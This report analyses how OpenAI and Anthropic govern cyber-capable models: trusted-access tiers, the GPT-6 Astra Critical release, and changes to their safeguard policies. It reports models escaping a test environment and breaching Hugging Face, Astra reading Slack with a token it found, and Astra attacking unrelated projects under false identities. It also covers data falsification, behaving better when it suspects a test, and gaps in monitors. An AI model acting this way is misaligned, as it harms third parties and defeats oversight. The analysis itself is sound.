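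Much of what Red adds comes from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark of turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a harder one under its standard limits and on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. Even so, OpenAI used it to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which together let an attacker corrupt memory and escape one of the browser's protective barriers. OpenAI also used it to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges. OpenAI rated the model High but not Critical.

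### Checks before and after approval

Individuals who want Daybreak Blue need a paid plan, an identity check, and a physical security key for signing in. The key protects against a thief who has only the password. OpenAI first said it would require keys from 1 September, then gave existing users until 1 October. Someone who removes the key can lose access and then has to verify their identity again. Organisations go through a separate review of their security work and intended uses, and their administrators choose which employees or projects get access. The looser settings are off by default.

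OpenAI continues to monitor approved users, and can still block, slow or reroute a request that looks like offensive cyber activity or is too ambiguous. Some protections were unfinished or optional when GPT-5.6-Cyber came out. OpenAI "strongly" encouraged customers to use a mode that checks an agent's riskier actions before it carries them out, but did not require it. It promised better monitoring in the coming weeks and a system card with further evaluations later. Both should have come before release, because the model's main safeguard is the company's knowledge of its users. Releasing the model first left customers without the documentation of residual risk that NIST recommends under Manage 1.4.

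OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised for the disruption but did not disclose whether the fault had given access to anyone who should have failed verification.

By 3 September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The total covers both tiers, but a count of Red users alone would be more useful for judging the risk because they can get almost any advanced request answered.

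### Anthropic's exemptions and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had been exempting some customers from its classifiers since it introduced the ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Its staff vetted each customer by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate and complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected information. Anthropic also paid contractors to look for markets selling access keys leaked by exempted organisations, because anyone who bought such a key would not need a jailbreak.

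Anthropic was much more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic decided against a general release. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists some of the results, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements first. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

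Project Glasswing grew from roughly 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June, a tenth as many as the 2,000 organisations and workspaces that OpenAI had approved by September. These figures slightly overstate how much more selective Anthropic was, because many of OpenAI's users have only Blue access. Anthropic chose its partners based on how much damage an attack on them would do, whereas OpenAI invited defenders to apply.

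*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 2 June, said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to offer this level of capability to everyone. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and called its safeguards robust enough for general use. Anthropic had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. The most likely explanation is that it gave up on precision, since Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise.

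When a user asks Fable 5 about offensive cybersecurity, a weaker model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, as with biology questions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this fallback happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Specialists see it far more often, and Anthropic tells people who use the model for security work to expect high fallback rates.

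In tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of exploitation and hacking tasks. The model also complied with none of the harmful single requests that an outside partner tried, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. More than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty work produced no universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

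Since August, Anthropic has offered some customers the results of Mythos 5's work without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The user cannot ask for an exploit. An attacker could still submit somebody else's code and use the list of flaws, so this approach depends on customers scanning only code they own.

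In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

- **Defense Access** is for defensive work and is open to individuals. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that test systems by attacking them, with up to 75 users each. Applicants need evidence such as professional certifications, an accreditation or a record of reported flaws.
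- **Specialized Access** is for attack testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users each. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

The existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. All three access levels include Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by level, and all prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, but organisations that already have an exemption can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic's monitoring of those customers is therefore weaker, and it has to rely more on trusting them.

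### How outsiders reached Mythos

Bloomberg reported in April that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using that member's access and details of Anthropic's past practices from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* gives the same basic account.

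Quiroz-Gutierrez's account relies on Bloomberg's, so it adds little independent confirmation. Anthropic said at the time only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. However, the route and dates closely match the unauthorised access by contractors that Anthropic described in its August risk report, so the two are probably the same incident. If so, Anthropic has confirmed that people without permission used the model.

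The group bypassed the vetting of Glasswing partners by going through a contractor's less secure systems. Anthropic's monitoring didn't detect the access, and the company learned of it from an outside source. Even a company that chooses its partners perfectly can lose control of a model if its suppliers can also access it.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. This reasoning is stronger than his claim that China must already have the model, for which he offered no evidence. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking the model, carelessly or on purpose. If 200 organisations have 100 users each, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 86 per cent. It falls to 39 per cent with 25 users each, the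 limit for Specialized Access. The limit would more than halve the risk in this example, but a programme of this size should still plan for a leak.

### Mitigation, avoidance or transfer

Trusted access does not fit any one of NIST's four responses, because the company treats different groups of people differently.

| Group or arrangement | What the company does | Closest NIST response | What can still go wrong |
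|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | Checks identity, limits uses, monitors | Mitigation | An impostor, a dishonest employee or a stolen account |
| The public and Mythos Preview | Does not offer the model | Avoidance | Someone gets in without permission |
| The public and Fable 5 | Sends offensive requests to a weaker model | Mitigation, close to avoidance if the classifier holds | A jailbreak or a missed request |
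| Contract terms | Make the customer responsible for staying within its approved use | Transfer of duties | The victim is not a party to the contract |

Trusted access counts as mitigation for vetted users because they have the capability and the activity goes ahead, but vetting and monitoring make harm less likely. It is unclear by how much. The tests of Fable 5's classifiers provide some evidence of how often the classifiers fail, but neither company has published a comparable figure for its vetting, such as the share of fake applicants who are approved. A red team could measure this share by applying under false identities.

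Withholding Mythos Preview from the public comes closer to risk avoidance, but only if the activity being assessed is offering the model to the public. If the activity is deploying the model at all, Anthropic went ahead with it, and the restriction is a mitigation that limits how many people can misuse the model. The distinction matters because a company that believes it has avoided a risk has little reason to keep measuring it. Suppose a public release would cause 100 units of expected harm a year. A restricted release might cause 2 units through vetted users. If it also had a 10 per cent chance of a leak that caused half the harm of a public release, that would add 5 units of expected harm. Most of the 7 units would then come from people who were never authorised to use the model. A developer should therefore record the risk of public misuse as avoided only if it also tests whether outsiders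 can gain access.

Both companies also shift some duties to their customers. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within the approved scope, requires them to provide legal attestations and forbids them to resell access. Anthropic requires internal red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target system has authorised each test in advance. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate approval, and a named company officer must sign off on it.

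Making the customer responsible for ensuring that tests are authorised resembles risk transfer. Unlike insurance, it can also make unauthorised attacks less likely if the customer takes the duty seriously, because the customer knows whether a system's owner has agreed to a test and the developer usually does not. But the contract transfers only the duty and perhaps the financial liability, so people outside the contract still bear the risk of harm. If a dishonest employee used the model to shut down a water utility, the town would lose its water regardless of who had to pay.

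OpenAI has come close to recording that it accepts the residual risk. In August it acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks "from misuse or misalignment", but it went ahead because it considered defenders' access crucial. This judgment about benefits belongs under Manage 1.1, which covers the decision on whether to proceed. The judgment does not reduce the residual risk from Red users, even if their work makes everyone's software safer.

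### Broad access and private gatekeepers

One reason to give many defenders access is that attackers will probably get similar tools anyway. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, restricting access gives defenders time, which helps little unless they use it. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about two months, and Mozilla used Mythos Preview to identify and patch 271 in Firefox. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools.

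Small organisations have the strongest claim to access, because they run water systems and local banks with few security staff. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for such defenders. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them, so subsidised access helps these organisations only if they also get help with repairs. A town with one engineer and a list of 300 flaws may otherwise be no safer for months.

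Critics worry about who chooses which organisations get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and pointed out that selective access lets the companies restrict dangerous capabilities while selling them. A security firm without access may lose business to a rival that has it, regardless of which firm is better. The analyst firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* concluded that the gap between the haves and have-nots in cybersecurity had just widened.

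OpenAI wrote in April that it would be neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria. But its later criteria include the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to judge objectively. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic publishes more detailed requirements and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Independent researchers can't apply for the top tiers at either company, though some of the best people in the field work alone.

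Governments can also cut off access. When the US export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 for everyone, vetted defenders lost access along with the people the restrictions were meant to stop. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cyber and technology sectors. A hospital that builds its defences around one restricted model risks losing access to it overnight.

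Some gatekeeping is unavoidable while the most capable models can do this much damage. The companies could make their decisions easier to challenge by publishing how many applicants they reject and why, how many approved users they later remove for misuse, and how long appeals take. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large-scale cybersecurity work like that begun under Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals from defenders whom the companies turn away, while the companies continue to do the vetting.

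## The release of GPT-6 Astra above the High threshold

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed above the High threshold of its Preparedness Framework. The company warned on 7 August 2026 that Astra's cybersecurity capability might be Critical, confirmed this on 1 September and released the model two days later.

Critical, the higher of the framework's two thresholds, covers new routes to severe harm. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new type of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by hacking military or industrial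 systems.

For a Critical model, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's actions in August only partly resembled a halt.

### From warning to release in 27 days

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical capability, and pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter security controls |
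| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in some training, and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases Astra |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its first conclusion on the night of 6 August, after several days of tests. The new controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. Work on Astra that already met these controls could continue.

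The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. It followed an incident in July in which other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that staff were already describing slower testing at a security conference in the days before the Astra announcement, so the pause was not simply a response to Astra's test results.

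OpenAI paused its largest training run for Astra but continued smaller runs and evaluations, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many other jobs remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed the release by some weeks.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

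The strongest evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, common research tools and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of a task). The experts supervised the work but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections, but the experts found that the test version lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

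Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into exploits, but it may have memorised some of the answers. In one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate on this test was 31.5 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later that month and rated High.

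Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place.

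The Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's own experts described success against two. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that Astra fell short, but OpenAI read the evidence cautiously and applied it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a strong critic of the release, agrees in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), his long commentary on the system card, that Critical was the right rating.

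### The rule to halt development

OpenAI did not publish a Critical standard before it resumed work. An appendix to the 2025 framework describes High standards for misuse safeguards, misalignment safeguards and security controls, but the framework has no Critical equivalents. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when some of the paused work had already resumed, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

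Two of OpenAI's posts partly filled the gap. The 18 August post listed new requirements for isolating, monitoring and testing its research systems, and applied the strictest of them to Astra. Under the 1 September post, safeguards for a Critical model must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. This was the closest OpenAI came to publishing a Critical standard that summer, but it appeared four days after the large run had restarted. It also sets no limit on how many attacks the safeguards may miss or how long they may take to contain one.

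The framework required OpenAI to specify a standard but not to publish it. OpenAI said it restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, so it may have had an adequate internal standard by 28 August, but outsiders can't check this. Even if it had one, the smaller runs earlier in August are hard to reconcile with halting development.

It makes more sense to apply the rule from the day a company can no longer rule out the capability, which is how OpenAI treats High biological capability. OpenAI could reply that the rule applied only once it had formally designated Astra as Critical. But it made that designation in the same post in which it judged the safeguards sufficient, so on this reading the required halt lasted no time. A developer could then avoid any halt by waiting to designate a model until its safeguards were ready.

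OpenAI said that the framework worked as a guide and that the company slowed down at "great cost" to its research. It also said it needed a broader approach than the current framework. The delay led to changes that included isolating risky work from the internet and monitoring every use of Astra with tools.

Critics doubt that such restraint will last. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* called the norm fragile and noted that, with no outside referee, the public had to trust OpenAI to slow itself down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require a pause.

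Mowshowitz objected on different grounds, arguing that a two-week pause means very little if a company can quickly move a generation ahead of Astra. OpenAI disclosed in September that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August, the day it restarted the large run, and that the model already outperformed every earlier one. Within days, OpenAI had 10,000 agents based on it working at once. His argument is more persuasive about the overall pace of development than about Astra, because the August work could make Astra safer even if it hardly slowed the company down.

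### Protections against malicious users

OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers three kinds of catastrophe: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. An attacker might split the work across several accounts so that each step looks permissible, or take over a trusted user's account.

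The first protection is training the model to refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of successful attacks fell by about four fifths. As with the biology jailbreaks, this comparison exaggerates the improvement. On difficult cyber conversations from real use, Astra's average safety score was 0.970, slightly below Sol's 0.983. The new training seems to have made Astra much harder to trick without making it better at judging every borderline request.

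OpenAI supplements the refusals with the same two-stage monitors and activation classifiers that it uses for biology. For people outside its trusted access programme, the monitors also block large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and attempts to chain several exploits.

The stricter setting for risky accounts also covers cybersecurity. Under it, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally accept, and the monitors analyze more of the account's activity. But an attacker with a new or stolen account starts with the ordinary setting.

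OpenAI also held back Astra's most advanced cyber functions. The public version can review and patch code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*. At first, only a small group of testers could use these functions, and OpenAI declined to name them to Fortune. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, but by late 2026 Blue users still had access only if their organisation had Red approval.

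In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with standard safeguards and 92 per cent with the Daybreak Blue settings. The public version therefore has nearly all of this skill but doesn't normally use it, and a jailbreak could give an attacker access to it.

### How well outsiders tested them

Four private red-teaming firms attacked the safeguards before release and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To count, a jailbreak had to get Astra to do a task that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave it able to do the task well. The firms could see which layer had blocked each attempt, an advantage ordinary attackers don't have. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI did not name the firms or publish how many hours they worked.

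OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. The company added protections against them and was still testing those protections when it released the model. Two days before the release, it had judged the safeguards sufficient in a post that described a new wave of red-teaming as still under way. OpenAI did not say whether it was prepared to reverse that decision at short notice if the remaining tests found problems.

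The UK AI Security Institute broke the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but the Astra system card includes no cyber jailbreak results from the Institute, though it does include the Institute's work on the model's own behaviour. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had gone through the standard testing process with the US government, which asked for no changes. Without published results, that statement is much weaker evidence than another round of attacks by the Institute would have been.

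Mowshowitz accepted that Astra was far more robust than its predecessor but thought a determined user would still be able to jailbreak it. In his view, the real defence is that OpenAI's monitoring may catch the user. OpenAI similarly considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

### Harm from the model's own conduct

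Protections against malicious users do little when the user has done nothing wrong. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found the service's secret access token and used it without permission to read Slack messages. A misuse classifier would classify the user's message as an ordinary debugging request. The user would pass vetting, and closing the account would punish the person whose security the model had breached.

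OpenAI's framework therefore treats a misaligned model, one that causes harm by acting against its users' or developers' intentions, as a separate route to severe harm with its own safeguards. A developer can argue that such a model is safe on any of five grounds:

- It is not capable of causing severe harm on its own.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm.
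- People and other AI systems oversee its actions and stop harmful ones.
- The surrounding system denies it the access it would need.

The Critical rating rules out the first argument for Astra, because that threshold describes attacks carried out without human help. The last argument is hard to rely on once customers connect the model to their own computers. OpenAI relies mainly on training Astra to behave well and uses a monitor as a second layer.

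The monitor reads Astra's private reasoning and actions as Astra works, and can pause or end the task if it detects a serious problem, such as deleting data the user wanted to keep. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as covering all external use of Astra with tools. According to the system card, however, the monitor does not run on one programming interface, where Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time. On some requests through another interface, it can raise an alert but cannot pause the work. Because it runs alongside the model instead of approving each action first, it may also step in too late. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which makes any monitor that reads it less dependable.

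The monitor may also wrongly interrupt honest users' long tasks, including ones unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Tests of Astra's training produced much better results than tests of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises and left a poorly protected service outside them as a tempting shortcut. Sol attacked the service in more than half of the tests, and Astra never did. In simulated coding work for OpenAI's staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. At Astra's rate of 0.063 per cent, a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would still see about six flags daily.

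The UK AI Security Institute got worse results from a different test, which gave Astra difficult simulated security exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects unrelated to the exercise. It wrote malicious code, invented false identities and first made useful contributions to win the developers' trust. Astra often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

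Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clear instructions are therefore an effective safeguard, but only if the customer anticipates the danger.

It is uncertain how far these results apply outside tests. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41 per cent of samples at one reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of Apollo's main test, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days and did not consider the low rates substantial evidence either way, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. Such suspicion can also make a bad result look worse than it is. The Institute noted that Astra often suspected its exercises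 were simulated and might attack only targets it believed to be unreal.

Mowshowitz went further and treated Astra's perfect score on the planted shortcut as a warning. He would have found a fall of 50 to 75 per cent reassuring, but he thought a sudden drop to zero on a test where the model would certainly be caught suggested that it had learned when to behave. However, both a well-behaved model and a badly behaved one that recognised the trap would leave the shortcut alone, so the result is weak evidence of safety rather than evidence of danger. OpenAI moved some way towards this view on 9 September by adding a note to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability elsewhere.

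Some attacks fall between misuse and misconduct. An outsider can hide instructions in a web page or file that Astra reads while working for an honest user. Gray Swan tested this with 1,810 attacks and estimated that an attacker given up to 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5 per cent of the time, down from 27 per cent for Sol. OpenAI cannot ban an attacker who has no account.

A misaligned model can also do harm before its developer releases it. OpenAI's internal monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if both time limits are met, a model could continue for up to an hour, which is long enough to use an exploit it has already written. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to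 the computing cost of the work it covers.

### Avoidance, mitigation and acceptance

In NIST's terms, the pause was risk avoidance while it lasted, because a stopped training run cannot cause harm. NIST similarly advises ceasing development when a system presents catastrophic risks. The avoidance was partial, since OpenAI avoided only the risk from the work it stopped.

OpenAI withheld the advanced cyber functions, much as Anthropic withheld Fable 5's biology skills. Withholding the cyber functions avoided the risk of offering them to the public but only mitigated the risk of the release as a whole, because they remain in the model.

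The refusals, classifiers and account restrictions mitigate risk mainly by making an attack less likely. The monitor for misconduct can also reduce the harm, for example by stopping Astra after it has deleted one folder instead of a whole archive. This fits Manage 2.4, which covers disengaging a misbehaving system.

Some of the responsibility moves to the customer. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be able to review what happened and let Astra continue. The user often knows best whether an action was authorised. But someone in a hurry may approve a step they don't understand, and that step could damage another company's systems.

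OpenAI's leadership accepted the remaining risk when it decided the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI disclosed several weaknesses, including gaps in its monitoring, so customers received much of the information that Manage 1.4 calls for. It did not estimate how much risk remained. It also applied the same "sufficiently minimize" test that it uses for High models, although a Critical model can do more damage.

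OpenAI's single judgement covered both misuse and the model's own conduct, although the evidence on the two risks differed in quality. OpenAI had several layers of protection against misuse, which four outside firms had failed to break. The evidence on the model's own conduct consisted of good results from tests that Astra may have recognised as tests, and a worrying result from the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI could have reported a separate conclusion on each risk and stated what evidence would lead it to withdraw the model. Customers who give Astra access to their systems most need the conclusion about the model's own conduct, because vetting their staff will not protect them from that risk.

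## How Anthropic and OpenAI change their own safeguard standards

A developer that judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient can also change what "sufficient" means. NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, and under Measure 2.6 a developer only has to show that residual risk is within that tolerance. For example, a developer that tolerates 8 units of risk can't release a model whose measured risk and safety margin add up to 9. If the developer raises its tolerance to 9, it can release the model, even though the model, its safeguards and the danger to everyone else haven't changed.

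Anthropic made a small change of this kind in May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4. Its ASL-3 Security Standard, which protects a model's weights from theft, had explicitly excluded from its scope only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. The reasoning is plausible, but the change added no protection and made the standard easier to meet in the month Anthropic first applied it.

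In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month interval ended, and the next version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) said in its history of the policy that the delay had produced better evaluations and posed minimal risk.

Early safety rules contain mistakes, and a company has to be able to correct them, so neither change is evidence of bad faith. But outsiders often can't tell a correction from a rule relaxed for convenience unless the company publishes its reasons and explains how the change affects the risk it accepts.

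### What version 3 kept and dropped

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept most of the protections from the ASL-3 Deployment Standard but dropped most of the rules for judging them. The table uses version 3.4, which took effect in July.

| ASL-3 Deployment Standard, 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Classifiers, controls on trusted users, red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence | Kept, with a promise of equally or more robust measures over time |
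| Seven criteria for deciding whether the safeguards suffice | Dropped |
| Robustness to "persistent attempts" at misuse | Classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers |
| Interim measures, or withdrawal of the model, if safeguards fall short | No equivalent rule |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological weapons only |
| Re-approval of safeguards at least once a year | A report on risk every three to six months |

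The new minimum for classifiers is hard to check because outsiders know little about the versions that Opus 4 launched with. Anthropic's newer designs have done better in red-teaming, so it might be able to weaken its current classifiers and still meet the minimum.

Under a minimum for protections, the remaining risk can also grow as models become more capable. The old policy aimed to keep that remaining risk, *r* × (1 − *e*), at an acceptable level, while the new minimum covers only *e*, the share of the original risk *r* that the safeguards remove. If a classifier removes 95 per cent of a risk of 100 units, 5 units remain. If a more capable model triples the original risk, the same classifier leaves 15 units, and Anthropic has still kept its promise about classifiers.

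The four capability thresholds in version 3.4 cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research. None covers cyberattacks. Anthropic made one of its most restrictive decisions when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, but no written cyber threshold required it to. Anthropic could also loosen those restrictions without breaching a cyber threshold.

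### Company plans and industry recommendations

For each threshold, Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It uses the industry-wide recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's recommendations to AI developers are close to what it expects to do itself. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's models or stealing their weights. Anthropic expects to do this itself, but it doesn't guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting.

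The gap between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do is wider for new weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to help design and deploy an agent as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic recommends safeguards that even such a team would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. But it designed the ASL-3 protections mainly to stop a novice who needs weeks of help, and it does not say that it expects to meet its own recommendation for this threshold.

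Under the 2025 version, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". That commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in a post on the day it took effect. The company thought parts of the old policy had worked. The ASL-3 requirement had pushed it to build better classifiers, the cost had been reasonable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version in 2023.

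The thresholds were much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain results gave them little reason to do so.

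Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest security levels alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which concluded that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

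Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

That concession weakens the case for such a broad change. Anthropic could have kept the unconditional commitment for biological misuse, where it had already found the safeguards affordable, and made an exception only for security measures that no company can achieve alone. Instead, it gave up the general commitment before competition forced it to choose. But a promise that a company expects to break falsely reassures the public, and Anthropic was open about withdrawing this one.

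### Risk Reports, the roadmap and external review

Anthropic now relies more on disclosure in place of the old commitment. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. For each threat, the report assesses the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, which is close to the ISO definition of residual risk. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk and report any noteworthy departure from the safeguards it described in the previous report. The August 2026 report has a section on Anthropic's changes to the policy.

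The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. They can also propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may not see a change before then.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic calls the goals ambitious but does not treat them as hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. It says it will try not to lower goals simply because it failed to reach them.

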